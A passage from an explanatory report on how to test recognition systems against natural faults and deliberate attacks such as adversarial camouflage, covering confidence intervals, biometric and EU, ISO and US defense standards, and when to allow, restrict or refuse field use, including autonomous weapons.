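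Models can even rank in opposite orders for robustness to natural faults and robustness to attacks. Oei and colleagues studied optical flow, the task of tracking how each pixel moves between video frames, and found that more accurate models tended to cope better with the natural disturbances they tested, although the trend was weak. Earlier research on attacks had found that more accurate models were more vulnerable, perhaps because they rely on fine detail that an attacker can alter. Choosing a model by its score on natural faults could therefore favor one that is easier to attack.

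The benchmarks are still worth running, because fog and misaligned sensors will affect the road-watching system whether or not anyone attacks it.

### What a test without failures can establish

If a system never fails in a test, its true failure rate could still be above zero. With a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably consistent with a perfect result is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

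(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, testers who see no failures in n independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the system's failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 trials, that limit is about 1%. The approximation works well from about 30 trials upward. For three trials, the exact limit is 63%, so an attack that didn't fool the system in any of three passes could still work more than half the time.

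For 90% of its flags to be correct, the road-watching system needs a false positive rate near 1 in 9,500. Showing that the rate is below this limit takes 28,458 independent vehicles with no false alarms by the exact formula, or 28,500 by the rule of three (3 × 9,500). At 10,000 vehicles a month, the test would take nearly three months, and someone would have to confirm that none of the vehicles was a sought tanker.

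A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true false-alarm rate is 1 in 19,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms across 28,458 vehicles. Testers can allow a few false alarms if they observe more vehicles.

| False alarms allowed | Vehicles needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 19,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 95,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
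| 0 | 28,500 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 45,100 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 59,800 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 73,700 | 46% | 99% |

The testers have to choose a row before they start. If they extend the test after each false alarm until the results are good enough, a system that doesn't meet the limit has several chances to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds.

### How uncertain a measured rate is

When a test produces both successes and failures, a 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably consistent with the result. The exact method excludes rates so low that the chance of getting at least as many successes as observed is 2.5% or less, and rates so high that the chance of getting as few or fewer is 2.5% or less. If testers repeated the experiment many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

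| Result in the MSF-ADV tests | Measured rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Altered cone hidden at 17 of 20 positions | 85% | 62–97% |
| Same test, only where a normal cone is visible, 14 of 16 | 87.5% | 62–98% |
| Altered cube hidden in 107 of 108 LiDAR frames | 99% | 95–100% |

For the cone, the small number of positions matters much more than the choice between the two ways of counting. Measuring a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 independent trials. Halving the uncertainty requires four times as many, so measuring the rate to within 5 points takes about 384.

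The intervals account only for chance variation between trials like those tested. For example, the 100 crashes in 100 simulator runs give an interval of 96% to 100%, but it applies only to the one cone and road used in those runs.

### Why video frames are not separate trials

The interval for the cube also assumes 108 independent trials, but the frames came from a vehicle driving around one object, and errors in neighboring frames tend to occur together.

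Statisticians describe this dependence with a correlation ρ. It is 0 if frames from the same pass are as independent as frames from different passes, and 1 if every frame in a pass gives the same result. For n frames in passes of m frames each, the number of independent trials that would give about the same precision is:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the 108 frames came from 6 passes of 18 frames each, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames in the same pass, they would be equivalent to 108 / (1 + 17 × 0.5), or about 11, independent trials. Even 11 successes in 11 trials give an interval of 72% to 100%, much wider than the 95% to 100% calculated from the frames.

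Using a faster camera to capture 60 frames in each of the 6 passes raises the effective sample size only from 11.4 to 11.8. Doubling the number of passes to 12, with 18 frames each, raises it to 22.7. The simplest solution is to record one result per pass, such as whether the system flagged the tanker, and calculate the confidence interval from those results.

Passages can be related too. Suppose 2,000 local trucks drive past 14 times each during the false-alarm test. If the correlation between passages of the same truck is 0.3, those 28,000 passages provide only as much information as about 5,700 independent ones. A test with no false alarms would then support a limit of about 1 in 1,900 instead of 1 in 9,500. This estimate is rough because the correlation can't be calculated from a test without false alarms. The testers should at least record how many different trucks they saw.

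Pan and colleagues list this kind of dependence among the main difficulties in analyzing field records, along with missing data on how much a system was used. Five reported false alarms could be a good result if 50,000 vehicles passed, but a terrible one if only 500 did.

### Why an attacker is not a random sample

All these calculations assume that future cases will resemble the tested ones. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary traffic if the test covers the right seasons and hours, but not for attacks, because an attacker looks for the unusual case in which the system fails.

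Suppose testers try 300 patterns chosen at random from 44,000, about the number the PatchHunter program could choose from in its attacks on stereo cameras, and none hides the tanker. By the rule of three, fewer than 1% of the patterns work, but that could still be as many as 440. If 440 work, an attacker who tries 800 patterns at random has a better than 99.9% chance of finding at least one. A program that learns from each attempt would probably need fewer tries.

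Even that calculation covers only the 44,000 combinations on the list. It gives no information about a differently shaped object, a laser or a pattern invented later. A mathematical guarantee can cover attacks nobody has tried, but existing guarantees hold only for small or narrowly defined changes.

Testers can still report how hard they searched and how well their best attack worked. For example, a team with a copy of the software might search for six weeks and find that its best pattern hides the tanker in 6 of 60 new passages. The 95% confidence interval for that pattern's success rate is about 4% to 21%. The team cannot use those 60 passages to calculate the chance that another team, or the same team in a seventh week, would find a better pattern.

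## The evidence needed before field use

No number of trials can rule out a better attack, so whoever approves a system must decide how much doubt is acceptable for its intended use. Laws and technical standards offer limited help with this decision, because most list what a developer must examine but hardly any set an acceptable error rate.

### What laws and standards require

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing whether a biometric system accepts fakes, such as photos and masks held up to its sensor. It defines two error rates for the liveness check:

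APCER = fakes accepted as genuine / all fakes of that type presented

BPCER = genuine users rejected as fakes / all genuine presentations

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER for bona fide presentation classification error rate. Testers calculate APCER separately for each type of fake because a low average can hide one that works. If a phone accepts 0 of 150 printed photos, 1 of 150 replayed videos and 30 of 150 masks, the average is 6.9%, but the APCER for masks is 20%.

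For a complete system, the standard adds another rate, the share of an impostor's fakes that pass both the liveness and identity checks. It sets no limits for these rates, so buyers and certification schemes choose their own. Google's requirements for Android, for example, have allowed the strongest class of face and fingerprint unlock to accept up to 7% of spoofs.

The US standards institute NIST runs public tests of face recognition software and publishes each product's rates of false matches and false non-matches. In 2023 it published a test of 82 spoof-detection algorithms against nine types of fake. The algorithms used ordinary photos and video, so the results don't cover depth sensors. NIST ranks products but does not pass or fail them.

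Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, suppliers must guard against tampered training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake," which would include an adversarial patch. The article sets no error rate, but suppliers have to declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use.

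Many of the systems in this field fall outside Article 15. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. Its list of high-risk uses excludes biometric checks that only confirm a person is who they claim to be, such as those that unlock a phone. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval law. The road-watching system isn't biometric, so Article 15 would cover it only on other grounds, such as use as a safety component in managing road traffic.

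The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to listed uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Suppliers should check the current text before relying on the original dates.

ISO 21448, a standard for cars, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, such as when low sun makes a camera misread a scene. It leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards, and developers set and justify their own acceptance criteria. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a written safety case, an independent assessment of that case, and a security plan, but it does not set a maximum error rate.

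### US weapons policy and the law of war

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is more explicit about opponents. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures." Designs that use AI must withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing," and the directive lists decoys among the possible causes of failure. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that the previous version used "ensure," which is a stricter requirement than "sufficient confidence."

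The directive gives no number for sufficient confidence and no minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, though it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on such thresholds. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, so a weapon that never fires would not meet the goal.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, and a particular model of tank does not count as such a group. A weapon told to attack any tanker of one model would therefore be autonomous. Senior officials would normally have to approve it before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. The directive does not cover an unarmed camera that only logs traffic.

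The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* dates the order to June 5, which puts the deadline in early September. No new version appeared to be public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

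The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives detailed test procedures. Tests of whether a system can survive attack must include evasion (deceiving the model) and data poisoning (tampering with its data). Testers must also keep a data set that developers never see, covering both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The manual sets no pass mark. It also doesn't yet cover generative AI, so it would not apply to the vision-language model that mistook a sports car for a police car in *CHAI*.

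The law of war applies to every weapon, including those that use software. Under the principle of distinction, forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. The protocol does not set a numerical threshold for doubt. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts distinction as binding.

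The protocol expressly permits camouflage and decoys, though it bans pretending to be a civilian in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy. An army that uses recognition software must therefore expect opponents to paint their trucks and build dummies.

| Rule or standard | Coverage of deliberate attacks | Maximum error rate | Who decides what is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Fakes shown to a biometric sensor | None | Buyer or certification scheme |
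| NIST face tests | Separate test of spoof detection | None | Buyer |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Names adversarial inputs and data poisoning | None | Supplier, under regulators' supervision |
| ISO 21448 | Leaves them to cybersecurity standards | None | Developer |
| UL 4600 | Requires a security plan | None | Developer, with an independent assessor |
| DoD directive and test manual | Name spoofing, evasion and data poisoning | None | Senior defense officials |
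| Law of war | Permits camouflage and decoys | None | Commanders and legal reviewers |

### From test results to an argument

None of these texts supplies a threshold, so the system's owner has to set one and defend it, usually with an assurance case. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides an assurance case into claims, evidence and an argument. The claims state what must be true for the system to be acceptable. The argument explains why results from a particular test should hold in the field.

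In one study of military AI agents, the researchers consider the weak part to be the argument that test results apply to real use. An agent can pass every required test without anyone showing that the tests resemble the conditions it will face. The study doesn't cover conventional recognition models, but they have the same problem if testers use plain tankers and the opponent paints its own.

In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) apply a similar method to a driverless regional train. They break broad goals such as "robustness" into narrower requirements that the system either meets or fails. They also warn that a threshold for one component can give false confidence, because its effect on the whole system may be unclear. For the road-watching system, a limit on missed passages is therefore more useful than a limit on depth error.

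Suppose the owner writes down these requirements before testing:

- In ordinary daytime traffic, 20 to 80 meters away, the system flags at least 85% of the sought tankers and at most 1% of other vehicles.
- An attacker who has a captured unit and six weeks to study it can get a tanker past unnoticed in at most 25% of passages.
- When the color and depth results conflict, the system names no vehicle and sends the picture to an operator.

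The following results are invented.

| Item in the file | Result | Requirement met? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | One road, in dry weather, by day | Rain and night are not covered |
| Sought tankers, no attack | 285 of 300 passages flagged (95%) | Yes |
| Other vehicles, no attack | 100 of 20,000 passages flagged (0.5%) | Yes |
| Attack on color data only, in software | 72% of tankers flagged | No limit set |
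| Attack on depth data only, in software | 80% of tankers flagged | No limit set |
| Painted tarpaulin designed before the stereo defense was added, live trial | 6 of 60 passages unnoticed | Yes |
| Tarpaulin redesigned to beat the defense, live trial | 31 of 60 unnoticed, 6 referred to an operator, 23 flagged | No |
| Milk tanker disguised as the sought model, live trial | 48 of 60 passages flagged | No limit set |
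| One sensor covered or misaligned | Operator alerted in 100 of 100 trials | Yes |

The live trials used the complete system, so the results include the effects of the tracker and the rule for raising a flag. The stereo defense looks for repeating patterns. Against the old tarpaulin, the 95% interval for the rate of unnoticed passages ends at about 21%, below the 25% limit, so a team that tested only that tarpaulin would have approved the defense. Against the redesigned tarpaulin, the interval is about 38% to 65%, entirely above the limit.

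Covering a sensor always produced an alert, but the tarpaulin usually did not. In the 31 unnoticed passages, the color and depth results agreed but were both wrong, so a rule for handling disagreement between them can't help.

Repeat passages by the same trucks do not change the conclusions for ordinary traffic. If 60 tankers made five passages each, with a correlation of 0.3 between passages of the same truck, the 300 passages carry about as much information as 136 independent ones. The lower end of the interval for the detection rate then falls from about 92% to 90%, still above the required 85%. If 5,000 other vehicles made four passages each, with the same correlation, the upper end of the interval for the false-flag rate is about 0.7%.

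An independent team should run these tests, using passages the developer has never seen and attacks the team designed itself. If the developer reported a detection rate of 99% on its own recordings and the independent team measured 95%, the file would use the 95%. The difference would suggest that the software learned some details of the developer's trucks or site.

Independent checks are harder to obtain for weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on its review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). People outside the government therefore can't tell whether a weapon passed because the evidence was strong or because the limits were loose.

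The evidence in the file does not show that the system meets the attack requirement. The owner can improve the system and repeat the test, or use the system for a narrower purpose. Richard and colleagues similarly find that evidence about military agents can support narrow claims but not broad ones about a whole system. Here the narrow claim would be that a flag is a good reason for an operator to look. In ordinary traffic, about one flagged vehicle in six is a sought tanker, compared with one in a thousand of all passing vehicles. But if somebody may be hiding a tanker, the lack of a flag is poor evidence that none passed.

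### Watching for changes after approval

Reviewing flags can't reveal misses, so the owner has to keep sending known tankers past the cameras after approval. One schedule is five a week, at unannounced times, with an investigation if the system misses two or more. With m as the miss rate, the chance of an investigation in any week is:

1 − (1 − m)⁵ − 5m × (1 − m)⁴

| True detection rate | Chance of an investigation each week |
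|---|---|
| 95% | 2% |
| 85% | 16% |
| 50% | 81% |

The check triggers a needless investigation of a healthy system about once a year. It would probably catch a sudden collapse within a week, but would take about six weeks on average to catch a slide to 85%. With more passages, it would catch the slide sooner.

Testing the system on known tankers with no camouflage can reveal a dirty lens or a bad software update, but not a vulnerability to a new camouflage pattern. Some of the known tankers should therefore carry copies of the patterns the opponent is using. The system's owner should also track how often the sensors disagree, because a sudden rise may mean that someone is testing attacks.

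Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to an AI system and retesting whatever it affects, because evidence from the old version may no longer be valid. The Department of Defense applies a similar rule to autonomous weapons. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new senior review if it goes beyond what officials approved. Countermeasures matter most here, because an opponent can make the evidence out of date by adopting new ones, even if the system itself hasn't changed.

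| Change | Evidence that expires | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Error rates and all attack results | Ordinary traffic test and a new search for attacks |
| New camera, lens or spacing | Depth results and everything that depends on them | Distance tests, attacks and live trials |
| New enemy camouflage | Attack results | Trials with copies and variants of the pattern |
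| New road, season or hours | Error rates in ordinary traffic | Ordinary traffic test and the best known attacks |
| New action after a flag, such as lowering a barrier | The limits themselves | Set new limits, then test against them |

Retraining the model on a new camouflage pattern means testing it again. If the cameras haven't changed and the developer hasn't trained on the 20,000 recorded vehicles, the owner can run the new model on them overnight. Sixty live passages take a few hours. But the search for new attacks took six weeks, so that part of the evidence will never be current if the opponent changes its paint every month.

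The Pentagon's test manual requires a monitoring plan and criteria for retesting. But Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, found that the department's main process for buying software gives weak or no direction on when to retrain a model and how to manage declining performance. Supplementary guidance fills some of the gaps, but program offices have to interpret it themselves.

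Military services also face pressure to test less often. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order on counter-drone weapons that bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The rule avoids duplicate work, but it is safe only if officials count a new enemy tactic as a material change.

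The same order allows interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. A time-limited approval would also suit the road-watching system. It could last six months, end early if any change listed in the table occurs, and name the person who must stop the system or renew the evidence when the approval ends.

### Allow, restrict or refuse

The evidence is good enough to allow face unlock on the phone that accepted no photos, one video and 30 masks. With no successes in 150 attempts, the true rate for photos is probably below 2%, and an owner whom the phone rejects can enter a passcode. Masks succeeded in 20% of attempts, and at that rate a thief with a mask has a 67% chance of getting in within five independent tries. Few thieves will pay for a custom mask just to unlock a stranger's phone, but a large bank transfer could justify the cost, so the phone should require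 a passcode for such transfers.

The decision is to restrict the road-watching system to sending flagged pictures to an operator in dry daylight on the tested road. Nobody may treat an unflagged vehicle as cleared, and a flag must not lower the barrier automatically. If finding every tanker is essential, guards have to inspect vehicles by another method, whether or not the system flags them.

The decision is to refuse field use for a weapon that acts on the same identifications. About five in six of the system's flags are wrong in ordinary traffic, and it flagged 80% of disguised milk tankers. An opponent could disguise a civilian truck so that the weapon destroys it.

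The refusal would stand even if the system never confused the two models. An army and a fuel company may own the same model of tanker, and an army may also carry fuel in a milk tanker. Whether a truck is a lawful target depends on what it is and how someone is using it or intends to use it, and the file has no evidence on ownership or use.

### The case for bounded use of force

The decision may be different for other weapons and places. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that debates about military AI should concern particular systems and uses, because criticisms of one often don't apply to another. An article in War on the Rocks makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the law of war would fail its legal review, as would any other weapon that cannot comply. The article suggests that accuracy is easier to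 demonstrate against enemy ships than against some other targets.

Limiting where and when a system operates can make its flags much more likely to be correct. Suppose the road-watching software operated inside an enemy fuel depot where nine in ten vehicles were the tankers it was looking for. With the same error rates as before, more than 99.9% of its flags would be correct if there were no adversarial attack. Decoys would lower that figure, but hitting an empty decoy where there are no civilians would waste a weapon without killing anyone.

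Most of the proof then depends on the claim that no civilians are present. Recognition tests can't establish this claim, which requires recent surveillance and can become false within minutes if a delivery driver arrives. The Department of Defense requires weapons to stay within limits of time and area that match the commander's intentions. If a weapon can't do so, it must stop the attack or get operator input before continuing. Testers can check whether a weapon stays within those limits more easily than they can show that it recognizes every possible disguise.

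This position is convincing where no civilians are present, the targets are objects and a mistake would do little harm. It is much less convincing for a weapon used on a public road.

### The case for relying on human approval

Some defenders of these systems accept that the software will make mistakes and rely on a person to catch them. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as the power to override the machine, from indirect control, which comes from trust in how it performs. The paper quotes a US delegation's warning that an operator who reflexively approves whatever a weapon recommends exercises "little, if any, judgment."

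US policy doesn't guarantee even that approval. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the 2023 directive, like the original, doesn't require a "human in the loop." It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which can include judgment exercised before launch.

The practice may also be changing. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In June, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision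 to the annual defense bill to keep lethal force under human authority.

Human approval can make up for some gaps in the test evidence, but testers must measure how many. Wood and colleagues note a common objection that decision-support software may worsen automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. Testers can add known errors, including misidentified disguised trucks, to the operator's normal queue and record how many the operator approves. The test should use the same screen, workload and time limit as real operations.

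If the operator rejected only half of the disguised milk tankers, half of the software's worst mistakes would still become attacks. A separate camera view or a patrol report could help the operator reject more of them, because the disguise wasn't designed to fool either source.

### The case that no test is enough for force against people

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) recommends that the United States pursue legally binding international rules and extend its domestic policy beyond the Defense Department, since the current directive doesn't cover the CIA and other agencies. It notes that dozens of countries and the International Committee of the Red Cross support a treaty against autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. Since 2021, the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

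Opponents' ability to adapt is a strong reason for that position, because testers can't measure the error rate for a disguise that nobody has tried yet. People can change their appearance more easily than tankers can, by putting on a coat or picking up a tool. Their legal status can also change within seconds. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, even though the soldier's uniform, face and body shape are the same.

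Defenders can argue that human soldiers also misidentify people, and that the law requires feasible precautions, not certainty. A ban could lead to more deaths if a machine made fewer mistakes than the soldier it replaced. That comparison is fair for ordinary errors but harder to make under attack. Soldiers differ from one another, while a thousand drones with the same software may all make the same mistake when they detect the same pattern, until someone notices and updates them.

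To settle the matter, defenders would need to test people and machines in the same places, against the same opponents determined to deceive them, and include surrendering and wounded soldiers among the cases. They would also have to show that the results remain valid for longer than an opponent needs to find a new trick. None of the attack studies described so far comes close to such a test. Most concern cars, signs and faces, and the few live trials involve a handful of objects. These studies give no basis for letting a weapon choose people as targets without a human deciding on each attack.
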